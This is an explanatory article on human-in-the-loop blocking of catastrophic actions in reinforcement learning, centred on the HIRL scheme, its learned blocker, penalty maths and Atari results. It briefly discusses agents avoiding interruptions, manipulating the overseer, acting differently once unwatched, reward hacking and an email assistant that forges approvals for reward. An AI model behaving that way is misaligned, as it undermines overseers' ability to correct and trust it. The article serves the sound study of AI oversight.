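# Blocking catastrophic actions while an agent learns from humans

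## Why learning by trial and error can cause irreparable harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Nobody has to show it the right move. This works well in a video game, which anyone can restart. On a road or in someone's mailbox, some failures are permanent, and an agent at the start of its training cannot tell which ones. One proposed remedy is to have an overseer check each action before it takes effect and block the unacceptable ones. The overseer is at first a person and later a program trained on that person's decisions.

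### Rewards, policies and reward models

Ghasemi and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop. At each step the agent observes a state (in chess, the layout of the pieces), chooses an action (a move), receives a reward, and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It may be random, giving one move a 50% chance and two others 30% and 20%. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

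return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters. A reward of 1 point at every step, forever, has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

An agent must explore to improve its policy. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that exploring means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. Common methods either pick an action at random some of the time or treat untried actions as promising until experience proves otherwise, and neither method is designed to avoid danger. This matters most for model-free agents, which learn from trial and error alone. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can sometimes reject a bad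 plan before acting.

Unlike games, most useful tasks don't come with a score that can serve as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning one from people. A person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from this feedback to score behaviour as the person would, and the agent trains on those scores. Developers now use the same idea to tune language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual form, in which people compare two outputs and the reward model gives each a score such that the probability of preferring the first is σ(score₁ − score₂). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the first output scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability that people prefer it is about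 88%.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that an agent can recover from anything. This assumption, called ergodicity, means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that researchers present it as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practice. They give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

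Averages can hide irreparable losses. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The short route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on one trip in a hundred. The safe route takes 20 steps. The short route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so the short route looks better. But a robot that always takes it completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

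In that example, the robot itself is harmed and loses points. Harm to other people may not affect the reward at all, so *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) does not define catastrophe by reward. It calls an action catastrophic if the human overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Driving too slowly is a tolerable mistake for a car that is still learning, but hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic. The paper considers an agent safe if it takes no catastrophic action during training. The following sections focus mainly on the paper's scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL).

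With this definition, nobody has to specify in advance what a catastrophe is, but what counts as safe depends on one person's judgement. If the overseer does not recognise that an action is dangerous, the action is not catastrophic by this definition, so an agent could satisfy the definition and still do serious harm.

Leike and colleagues focus on outcomes rather than actions, and list unacceptable outcomes among the obstacles to reward modeling. These are outcomes so bad that the agent has to avoid them altogether. For example, there are emails a personal assistant should never write. A robot might break its own hardware or injure a bystander, and a cooking robot might poison the food. Researchers rarely face this problem in simulation, where the worst outcome is having to restart the program.

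Leike and colleagues see two difficulties in avoiding such outcomes. A complex task always has parts the agent does not yet know, so it must learn about unsafe states without visiting them. It must also stay safe when its inputs change, either because the world differs from the training environment or because an adversary has crafted the input to mislead it. A reward model does not remove either difficulty. People normally give feedback on things that have already happened, and a learned model gives reliable scores only for situations like those in its training data, so its scores are least reliable for states nobody has visited. Leike and colleagues suggest feedback on hypothetical events as one possible solution, an idea that later researchers developed into learning from imagined situations.

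### Why a penalty is not enough

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model-free reinforcement learning agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. Penalizing catastrophic actions with a large negative reward can therefore make catastrophes rarer, but it cannot prevent the one from which the agent learns. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the more general point that no method can rule out undesirable consequences without some outside knowledge of the environment. An overseer is one source of such knowledge.

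Suppose, though, that the agent has learned exactly what the penalty is. It may still accept it. Leike and colleagues note that larger rewards later on can compensate for a negative reward now, and a small invented case shows how. An email assistant with γ = 0.99 earns 1 point per step for routine work, which is worth 100 points in all. One forbidden message, say a forged approval from the user's manager, carries a penalty of 50 points but opens up work that pays 2 points per step from then on. The return from sending the forgery is

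−50 + 0.99 × 2/(1 − 0.99) = −50 + 198 = 148 points.

Since 148 is more than 100, an agent that maximises its return sends the message. The penalty would have to exceed 98 points to reverse that choice. With γ = 0.9, the original 50-point penalty would have been more than enough, because forgery would return −32 points and honest work 10. Whether a penalty suffices therefore depends on γ, which is unrelated to how bad forgery is.

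Why not simply make the penalty enormous? Saunders and colleagues did something close to this in two of their three games, where they set the penalty well above the best total discounted reward an agent could earn, so that causing a catastrophe could never pay. There is also a theorem in favour of the approach. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, worked out how large a penalty has to be for the best policy to make unsafe states as unlikely as the environment allows. They take the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, R_min and R_max, and two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that any policy which eventually finishes takes to do so. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of finishing safely; it is 1 when actions fully decide the matter and falls towards 0 as luck takes over. The reward for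 an unsafe state must then lie below

(R_min − R_max) × D/C,

or below R_min itself if that is lower. With ordinary rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 10 steps and a controllability of 0.5, the threshold is −20. Any reward below it yields a safe policy in their sense, and any reward above it does not.

This answers the worry about outweighing, but only narrowly. In the setting of the proof, an unsafe state ends the episode, so the agent can earn nothing afterwards, whereas the forger in the example can keep earning. The theorem also describes the best policy, which the agent has only when learning is over, and even that policy only minimises the chance of harm. Computing D and C directly would require knowledge of every possible policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. Where chance plays a part, the estimate grows each time the agent enters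 an unsafe state, so the agent still has to make the mistake first.

Large penalties slow learning down. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes the dilemma for a robot that must reach a target among obstacles. The robot moves recklessly if the penalty for collisions is small and hardly explores if it is large.

A learned reward model makes the right penalty even harder to choose because, unlike a game, it has no maximum score that one can look up. Leike and colleagues warn that commonly used networks extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so extreme inputs can receive arbitrarily large scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent finds such a loophole. If a loophole gave the email assistant 10 points per step instead of 2, the penalty for the forgery would have to exceed 890 points, and nobody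 would have known to set it that high.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add an objection about accountability. If a developer replaces a firm requirement with a fixed-weight penalty, training can trade the requirement against performance. Lowering the weight relaxes the rule but can pass for routine tuning. A language model that must produce no unsafe answers may then produce a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, and the training objective contains no record that anyone agreed to this. Ramirez et al. recommend stating the requirement as a constraint and solving the constrained problem directly. In their illustrative method, the weight on a constraint typically starts at zero and rises while the model violates it. This addresses the accountability problem, but an agent trained this way in the real world would still learn from its violations.

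How much these arguments matter in practice has to be tested. In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them.

### Blocking, and the burden on the human

Leike and colleagues argue for side-constraints, which are rules that forbid certain actions outright and are separate from the reward. Their main argument is that if an agent cannot carry out an action, no later reward can make the action worthwhile. They add that penalties are even less reliable when the agent's model of the world is wrong, because the agent may expect a later reward that never comes. They propose learning the constraints from people with the same techniques used to train reward models, and cite HIRL as an example.

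Hand-written rules are the older alternative. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that real projects can often get by with hard-coded rules against catastrophic behaviour. Such rules may be enough for a machine with a few known ways to fail. Saunders and colleagues reply that they do not scale to complex settings, where accidents are too diverse for a programmer to list.

Learned constraints shift work from the agent to the human. Part of the appeal of reward modeling is that a person only has to judge results, while the agent works out which of its actions produced them. A person who blocks actions must understand in advance which ones can lead to an unacceptable outcome. In a kitchen that is mostly common sense, but in a corporate computer network it may be beyond any unaided person. Leike and colleagues suggest that other AI agents might then have to assist, which only helps if those agents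 are trustworthy.

An overseer also cannot always judge an action on its own, because its safety can depend on what the agent does next. Moldovan and Abbeel constructed a small example in which the same first move begins both a plan from which the agent can probably return to its starting point and a plan that is certain to end in a trap. They concluded that safety is a property of policies and that a list of forbidden states and actions cannot fully capture it. An overseer who knows the agent's habits may cope with such cases, but a fixed rule about single actions will either block the useful plan or let the agent begin the fatal one.

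### Why simulation and imitation do not remove the problem

An agent could explore dangerous actions in a simulator, where its mistakes are harmless, and then apply what it learns in the real world. Saunders and colleagues accepted this in principle but judged in 2017 that reliable transfer would need further advances. Safety matters most in tasks that involve people, but they thought it infeasible, for many tasks, to simulate people accurately, especially how people change their strategy in response to an AI system.

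An agent that starts by copying a competent human, rather than by trial and error, begins with sensible behaviour. Amodei and colleagues saw promise in using a few demonstrations to set a baseline policy and then limiting how far the agent can depart from it. But any gap between the human's behaviour and the agent's can produce an unsafe action, as Saunders and colleagues note, and further reinforcement learning can bring catastrophic behaviour back. Without that further learning, the agent does about as well as the person it copies, and its training data must come from people who are good at the task. Saunders and colleagues regard imitation as a useful start for an agent that an overseer still watches.

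The experiments on blocking support only part of this case. In the Atari games, the task reward was the game's own score, and the human only judged what was catastrophic. That judgement was partly artificial, because the researchers chose to count the paddle in Pong coming near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, although it does no harm in the ordinary game, and two of them served as the overseers. They did not test a blocker alongside a reward model learned from people, which is the combination Leike and colleagues have in mind. In that combination, both models could be wrong about the same unfamiliar situation.

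## How a human overseer blocks an action

The human overseer in HIRL approves or rejects each action before the agent takes it. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute that supported the work, compared the overseer to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who watches the road and takes control when an accident looks imminent. A safety driver, however, reacts to what the car is already doing.

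### One time step

Saunders and colleagues model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A function T gives the probability of each next state, and a function R gives the reward. One time step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The human looks at s and a together and judges whether the action is catastrophic.
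3. If it is not, a goes to the environment, and the agent receives the reward R(s, a) and the next state as usual.
4. If it is, the human sends a safe action a* to the environment instead. The environment responds with a new state and the reward R(s, a*). The agent observes the new state, but the human replaces the reward with a penalty, r*.
5. The program stores the pair (s, a) with a label, "blocked" or "not blocked". After a block it also stores a* and r*.

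The label describes the action the agent proposed, not the substitute. The stored pairs later become the training data for the blocker.

In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans, one of the scheme's designers, describes two moves in Pong, where the catastrophe is the paddle entering a zone at the bottom of the screen. In state 1, the paddle is some way above the zone. The agent proposes "down", the human allows it, and the paddle moves down. In state 2, the paddle is just above the zone. The agent proposes "down" again, but the human blocks the action and sends "up". The paddle rises, producing state 3. The game also returns a reward, usually 0 because Pong awards points only at the end of a rally, but the agent receives the penalty instead, along with state 3. It then proposes its next action.

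The program has now stored "down" twice, once as "not blocked" and once as "blocked". This is why the overseer has to judge the action and the state together.

### What happens in place of the blocked action

A human overseer can choose the substitute action a* while watching, but once the blocker takes over, a* has to be chosen another way. Ideally the blocker would also learn to imitate the human's choice of a*, but that is a harder learning problem, and Saunders and colleagues thought solving it was unlikely to change their conclusions. They used a simpler rule in each game.

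In Pong, the substitute action was always "up", which leads away from the forbidden zone wherever the paddle is. Few tasks have one action that is always safe, so Saunders and colleagues suggest that the human could instead write a table of substitutes for different situations.

In Space Invaders the player shoots at descending aliens from behind defensive barriers, and the catastrophe is hitting one's own barrier. To block such a shot, the blocker removed "fire" from the agent's action, so "move right and fire" became "move right" and the agent still moved as it had chosen. Blocking these shots could in principle have put the agents at a disadvantage, because a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the agents did not appear to use that strategy.

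Road Runner has no such substitute, because which move is safe depends on where the coyote is. The player controls a bird that the coyote is chasing, and the catastrophe is losing a life on the first level. When the blocker rejected an action, no action went to the game. The agent received the penalty and had to choose again until it proposed an action the blocker accepted.

If the blocker rejected every action, the agent would have none left to take, so Saunders and colleagues always allowed the action with the lowest danger score. Suppose the blocker rejects any action that scores above 0.5, and "left" scores 0.9, "jump" 0.8 and "right" 0.6. All three are above the limit, but "right" is still allowed. If "right" also leads into the coyote, the bird dies even though the blocker is on. The allowed action may not even be the least harmful one, because the score reflects how much an action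 resembles those the human blocked, not how bad the result would be. The rule also does not pause the game or call the human back.

The same difficulty arises with shields, which also stop unsafe actions but usually rely on a formal safety rule or a model of the environment instead of human judgements. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a default policy when no action is safe, which helps only if the default is less dangerous. In one version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action from outside the list, which assumes that one exists.

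### What the agent learns from a block

The agent in Pong receives no message that a human has intervened. As far as it can tell, pressing "down" just above the zone moves the paddle up and costs points. The overseer has in effect changed the rules of the game. For every pair (s, a) that the overseer blocks and replaces with a*, the agent experiences

T′(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a*) and R′(s, a) = r*,

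where s′ is the next state. All other transitions and rewards stay the same. Evans (2017), in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, describes this as the human interactively defining a new MDP. Saunders and colleagues considered that the changed rules might make a game harder to learn, but they saw no sign of this when they compared blocked agents with agents that they only penalized.

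The penalty has an easier job here than it has without blocking. With γ = 0.99, honest work was worth 100 points to the email assistant in the previous section, and only a penalty above 98 points would have deterred it from forging an approval. Now suppose that an overseer blocks the message and the assistant does nothing for that step. With the original 50-point penalty, the return from attempting the forgery is

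−50 + 0.99 × 100 = 49 points,

well below 100. A penalty of 1 point would also do, since the attempt would then return 98. Because the block keeps the assistant from the better-paid work that a forgery would open up, the penalty only has to make the attempt worse than an honest action, and the agent can learn this without anyone receiving a forged message.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* also allows training without a penalty, in which case the agent credits the unsafe action with the ordinary reward of its substitute. In state 2 of the Pong example, "down" and "up" both move the paddle up, so without a penalty the agent has no reason to prefer "up" and could go on proposing "down" forever, relying on the overseer. The shield then has to stay in place after training, because the agent never learns to do without it. The shield has to stay even if the agent is penalized. HIRL keeps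 its blocker running permanently because an agent may still try a penalized action at random or forget what it learned. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several learning signals and found that a penalty whenever the safeguard changed an action worked best.

Penalties can also teach the agent to avoid more than the overseer intended. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. When the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it would not be penalized. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers.

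An agent could also avoid penalties by interfering with the overseer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that an agent rewarded for finishing a task may learn to avoid interruptions, and cites a 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong on agents that learn neither to seek nor to avoid them. HIRL instead uses a penalty that is meant to discourage proposals that lead to a block. An agent in an Atari game cannot interfere with the human, so it can avoid blocks only by not proposing catastrophic actions. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that HIRL could still apply when the human is part of the agent's environment. But the overseer must then be able to block any catastrophic action that harms or manipulates the overseer or the channel used to intervene.

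### Why the scheme works with any learning algorithm

The overseer needs to know only the state and the proposed action, and the agent receives only a state and a reward, as it would from any environment, so the setup does not depend on how the agent learns. This idea comes from *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Stuhlmüller and Evans worked on both that paper and HIRL.

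Abel and colleagues describe an agent as a function that takes a state and a reward and returns an action. They write a "protocol program" that has the same inputs and outputs and can call on both the agent and the human. The program sits between the agent and the environment, standing in for each when it interacts with the other. It can change what the agent observes, what reward the agent receives, or what action reaches the environment. Given any list of forbidden state-action pairs, it can prevent all of them from being carried out.

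One example is a grid with pits of lava. The goal is worth 1 point, an ordinary cell 0 and a pit −200. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the human sends no action to the environment. The program returns the agent's current cell as its next state, with a reward of −200 or lower, which makes the agent less likely to try that step again. This works because the grid doesn't change when no action is sent. In Pong the ball keeps moving, so the overseer in HIRL has to send another action in place of the blocked one.

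Abel and colleagues tried the method on two small problems, using a program in place of the human. One was Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, where they counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle exceeded a speed limit. Over 400,000 actions, an agent without blocking had total returns about five times worse than those of a blocked agent. By the end, the unblocked agent had learned to avoid high speeds and was playing almost as well. The other was a simulated taxi, where the program stopped the agent from dropping a passenger in the wrong place. Blocking helped both Q-learning, which is model-free, and R-MAX, which is model-based, there. This supports the claim that the method works with different learning algorithms, but both problems were easy to oversee because a short program could recognise every forbidden action.

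Abel and colleagues show that an overseer with only rough estimates of how good each action is can still reliably block terrible ones, provided the errors are small compared with the harm. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and suppose that the human's estimates of these values are never wrong by more than β. The program blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate in that state. This rule never blocks the best action, because at worst the human rates that action β too low and another β too high, which makes a gap of 2β. Any action that gets through is at most 4β worse than the best one. In the lava grid, estimates wrong by as much as 40 points would still be good enough to block every step into a pit, because such a step loses 200 points and 4β would be only 160.

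But the result is weaker than Abel and colleagues state. They apply the 4β limit to the agent's whole policy, but they prove it only for a single action. An agent that lost 4β at every step would lose up to 4β/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100 times as much if γ is 0.99.

Treating the agent as a black box also has drawbacks. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot ask the human informative questions, and that the human cannot tailor advice to what the agent already knows or how it explores. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that works inside the agent, removing unsafe actions before it chooses, so the agent doesn't have to propose an action, take a penalty and try again. If an agent in Pong would choose "down" with probability 0.7, "up" with 0.2 and "stay" with 0.1, removing "down" and rescaling the rest gives "up" a probability of two thirds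 and "stay" one third. But the learning algorithm has to accept a list of permitted actions, and someone or something has to judge every possible action at every step, whereas a human overseer in HIRL judges only the action the agent proposes.

### When a human can intervene in time

The environment has to be slow enough for a person to follow. Saunders and colleagues slowed the Atari games down while the human was watching. Tasks that are fast by nature can't be slowed down, and slowing a computer task that could run at any speed might make the agent take too long to learn. Saunders says in the Q&A that even a safety driver can find it difficult to notice a problem and react in time. He suggests a chatbot as a practical use for HIRL, with a person who reviews its replies and holds back the offensive ones. Unlike a moving car's actions, the replies can be delayed until the person has reviewed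 them. Researchers who train robots often rely on methods in which a human takes over control, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several of these.

The human must also recognise the danger before the harm occurs. In *Modular (“agent-agnostic”) Human-in-the-loop RL*, Evans lists this among the method's assumptions and puts a question mark beside the requirement that the human make no mistakes. But checking that an action is safe is often easier than choosing the best action, so the overseers in the Atari experiments did not need to be good at the games.

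The overseer's replacement actions did not need to be good because Saunders and colleagues chose only locally avoidable catastrophes, which the agent can still avert by changing the last action before they happen. In Pong, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can always move up. But when the ball is about to pass the paddle, often no move can save the point, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer would have had to block that earlier move, which may have looked harmless at the time.

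Driving has catastrophes of both kinds. Abel and colleagues note that a slow car can avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second, whereas a fast one cannot. A car that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 0.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead of the faster car, it cannot stop in time. Unless the car can swerve, an overseer who can only replace one action with another has no safe action to substitute. The overseer would have had to act earlier, by blocking the car from driving that fast where people might step out.

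Evans suggests that the human can create a safety margin by blocking actions well before they become dangerous. The margin allows for slow reactions, and the broader category of blocked actions may be easier for a blocker to learn. However, the agent loses some safe actions, and the human still has to know roughly when a catastrophe becomes unavoidable. According to Evans, avoiding every death in some Atari games while still scoring would require playing very well from the start. An overseer of those games would need an expert player's skill or a dynamics model that predicts the result of each move.

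## How a classifier learns to block in the human's place

An agent may need millions of frames to learn an Atari game, far more than a person can watch. In HIRL, the human therefore oversees only the start of training, and then the blocker takes over.

In a very small environment, the blocker could be a list. Evans describes a program for grids that stores every pair of state and action the human has blocked, and blocks the agent whenever it proposes one of them again. In principle, the human can leave once the agent has tried every action in every state. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for this, so its blocker must also judge frames that nobody has labelled.

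### From the human to the blocker

In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a human oversaw a new agent in the slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. The researchers then paused the game and trained the blocker on the stored decisions. They restarted the game at its usual speed, and the blocker checked every action for the next 12 to 24 hours, the normal training time for such agents.

The human hands over to the blocker once it performs well on held-out data, meaning decisions that the researchers did not use for training. Researchers can also use the trained blocker to screen a different agent's actions without collecting new labels.

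The classifier's training data contain only the catastrophes that the agent happens to attempt. In Space Invaders, the agent hid to the left of the first barrier to avoid penalties, so the human would have waited a long time to see it shoot the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues solved this by alternating the player's starting position between left, centre and right from episode to episode. They returned to the normal starting position once human oversight ended.

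Evans suggests creating more training examples from each observed catastrophe, either by adding noise to it and keeping the label or by using a generative model. He also considers an agent advanced enough to choose which situations the human sees and so influence what the blocker learns. As a check, he proposes running simpler agents in the same environment and comparing the situations they reach.

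### Why the blocker never retires

Even a trained agent may take some actions at random. The Space Invaders agent took only random actions at first, then that share fell to 1% by step 1.25 million and stayed there. At that rate, the 1.25 million steps left in its schedule would include about 12,500 random actions, any of which could be a shot at a barrier.

A trained agent can also forget what it learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Once an agent avoids a catastrophic action, its new experience no longer includes the penalty for it. As the agent's network adjusts to this experience, it can lose what it learned about the penalty, so the agent tries the action again. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still proposed a catastrophic action about once in every 100 games.

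Saunders and colleagues explain that the blocker does not forget in this way because it stays fixed after training. But it also learns nothing new. If the labels contain no example of some kind of catastrophe, the blocker has to guess, and it will keep making the same guess until someone retrains it. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further periods of oversight. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says that a full handover may be impossible in many domains. If an agent reaches some situations only late in training, either a human has to watch throughout or the system needs a way to detect new situations and call the human back.

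Permanent blocking might also help with an agent that can tell when the human leaves. Evans argues that such an agent has no reason to behave differently after the blocker takes over, since the blocker stops catastrophic actions just as the human did. This holds only if the blocker is as reliable as the human.

### The network and its training data

The blocker is a small convolutional neural network, which scans an image with filters that detect local patterns. Its input is a colour frame of 105 × 80 pixels, or 25,200 numbers. The agent in Pong and Road Runner gets less detail, with a 42 × 42 greyscale image, or 1,764 numbers. The blocker has no pooling layers, which many image networks use to summarise neighbouring values in a way that loses their exact positions.

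After the convolutional layers process the frame, the network adds the proposed action, encoded as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the action. Two more layers combine the frame and the action into a danger score between 0 and 1.

A small network was enough for Pong, with two convolutional layers of 4 filters each followed by two layers of 10 units. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues used four convolutional layers of 16 filters each and two layers of 20 units. In these two games they also used dropout, switching off half the units at random during training so that the network would not simply memorise its examples.

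Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives an action the score p, the loss is

−ln p if the human blocked the action, and −ln(1 − p) if the human allowed it.

A score of 0.9 for an action the human blocked adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a score of 0.01 adds 4.6. A score of 0.99 for an action the human allowed also adds 4.6, so the loss penalizes misses and equally confident false alarms by the same amount.

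Catastrophic actions are also rare in the data. In Pong, the human labelled about 20,000 observations, of which only 120, or 1 in 166, were catastrophic. A network that ignored the picture and gave every action a score of 1/166 would have an average loss of 0.037. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues therefore weighted the examples so that blocked and allowed actions counted equally overall. With Pong's proportions, each blocked action would count as much as 165 allowed ones, and the same network's loss would rise to about 2.6.

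With this weighting and the same proportions, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of only 1 in 166 that the human would block the action. So 0.5 is not a natural threshold between safe and catastrophic actions.

Human overseers make mistakes, and the blocker learns from them. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues reviewed episodes by hand, looking for frames where the blocker's output differed from the human's label. In Road Runner, they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels of an early blocker and retrained it, after which the agent died about a twentieth as often. This method works best for isolated mistakes, because if an overseer makes the same mistake every time, the blocker learns it and its output matches the wrong label.

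### Choosing the threshold

The blocker stops any action that scores above a threshold. Suppose the human blocked five actions, and the network scores them 0.97, 0.91, 0.88, 0.62 and 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 misses the last one. Lowering it to 0.3 catches all five but also blocks every safe action that scores above 0.3.

A single wrong label can make this trade-off much worse. If the overseer accidentally blocked a harmless move that the network scores at 0.02, the threshold would have to be below 0.02 to catch everything the human blocked, and the agent might then be unable to do much.

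Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task. This way, the early errors mostly slow the agent down. If the threshold started high and came down, the researchers would learn it was too high only when a catastrophe got through.

The catastrophes already in the data limit how high the threshold can be set. Saunders and colleagues chose a threshold that would catch all of them, as far as possible, and found this sufficient for their games. In a harder task, every threshold low enough to catch the known catastrophes might block too many actions for the agent to learn. The blocker would then need better data or a better network.

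### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy is the share of decisions a classifier gets right. In the Pong data, a classifier that never blocked anything would be right 165 times out of 166, an accuracy of 99.4%, but would miss every catastrophe. A useful test has to count misses and false alarms separately.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) did this for blockers in a simple grid game in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. The agent has to cross an island, and entering the water counts as a catastrophe. They trained some blockers on data from a model-free agent and others on data from an agent that planned with a learned model of the game. Three of the results show how misleading accuracy can be. The last column is not in the paper but follows from its figures.

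| Source of training data | Accuracy | Catastrophic actions caught | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent, 750 steps | 55% | 100% | about 88% |
| Planning agent, 750 steps | 85% | 92% | about 22% |
| Planning agent, 1,000 steps | 89% | 100% | about 21% |

The blocker with 85% accuracy misses 8% of catastrophic actions, while the one with 55% accuracy misses none because it blocks almost everything, including nearly nine in ten safe actions.

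A blocker that catches every catastrophe in a held-out test can still miss some later. Prakash and colleagues trained blockers on 1,000 steps, then used them to oversee agents for the rest of the agents' training. The planning agent's blocker had caught every catastrophic action in the test, but the agent still entered the water 22 times, compared with 100 times without a blocker. The test may have contained too few catastrophes to reveal the blocker's weaknesses, or the agent may later have reached situations unlike those in the test.

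### How many catastrophes get through

Let f be the share of catastrophic actions that a blocker misses. If an agent makes k independent attempts at catastrophic actions, the chance that none gets through is

(1 − f)^k.

A blocker that misses 1% of catastrophic actions has a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 attempts, and about a 0.004% chance of stopping all of 1,000. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 1,000, it can miss no more than about 1 in 20,000.

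Tests on held-out data cannot easily show that a blocker is this reliable. Suppose that it catches all n catastrophes in a test. A blocker that misses a share f would do so with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Unless n is very small, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug safety.

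The Pong data contained 120 catastrophes. If the blocker had caught all 120 in a test, the upper limit for f would have been about 2.5%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would lead to 25 catastrophes on average. This calculation, which Saunders and colleagues do not make, assumes that the attempts are independent and that the agent keeps meeting the same kinds of situations as in the test.

The real test must have been weaker, because some of the catastrophes were needed to train the blocker. If a fifth were held out for testing, n would be 24 and the limit about 12%. Catastrophes used to choose the threshold don't count as test cases either, because the researchers set the threshold to catch them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 new catastrophes without a miss, 25 times as many as in the whole Pong dataset.

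These limits are the worst rates compatible with the test, and the true rates may be far lower. The Pong blocker stopped every attempt during the agent's training. Before such a run, however, a small test with no misses gives little evidence of how well the blocker will work. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm, and they cite an earlier warning that zero false negatives in a diagnostic test can cause unreasonable optimism.

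Both assumptions behind the calculation can fail. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, unlike patients in a drug trial, who are separate people. If the paddle tries to enter the forbidden zone on ten frames in a row, the data gain ten labelled catastrophes but little more information than one would give. Evans notes that the blocker's samples are not independent. Misses can also cluster, so a blocker that is reliable almost everywhere may fail repeatedly in one corner of the screen. The situations also change as the agent improves and reaches new parts of the game, and this distribution shift caused serious failures in Road Runner.

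### What false alarms cost

A blocker that stops every action never misses a catastrophe, but the agent learns nothing about the game. In Pong, where "up" replaces every blocked action, the paddle would go to the top of the screen and stay there.

Most actions are safe, so even a blocker with a low rate of false alarms will regularly block safe ones. Suppose a blocker wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions and misses 1% of catastrophic ones. In a Pong game of 1,000 frames, it would block about 10 safe actions. A trained agent that attempts one catastrophe in 100 games would get past it only about once in 10,000 games. The agent therefore experiences false alarms far more often than misses, although the misses do the serious harm.

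Some direct evidence of false alarms comes from Pong. Evans reproduces pages from an earlier draft of the HIRL paper that plot the blocker's output in one game against the paddle's distance from the forbidden zone. The blocker correctly stopped "down" just above the zone. At smaller distances, which did not occur in its training data, it stopped "down" and most "up" moves, although moving up is the way out. The draft reports that the blocked agent ended with a slightly lower score than an agent that was only penalized, and attributes this to an overly conservative blocker. In the published version, Saunders and colleagues found no harm to the agent's learning.

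Each false alarm also brings a penalty, which can teach the agent to avoid useful work. Suppose that the email assistant from the earlier examples earns 1 point for each routine message, and that the blocker wrongly stops 3% of these messages at random, with a penalty of 50 points. The average return per message is then

0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 50 = −0.53 points.

Sending nothing returns 0, so the assistant learns to send nothing. With a penalty of 1 point, the average would be 0.94 and the assistant would keep working. A 1-point penalty is also enough to deter a forgery that the overseer blocks, so a larger one mainly increases the points lost to each false alarm.

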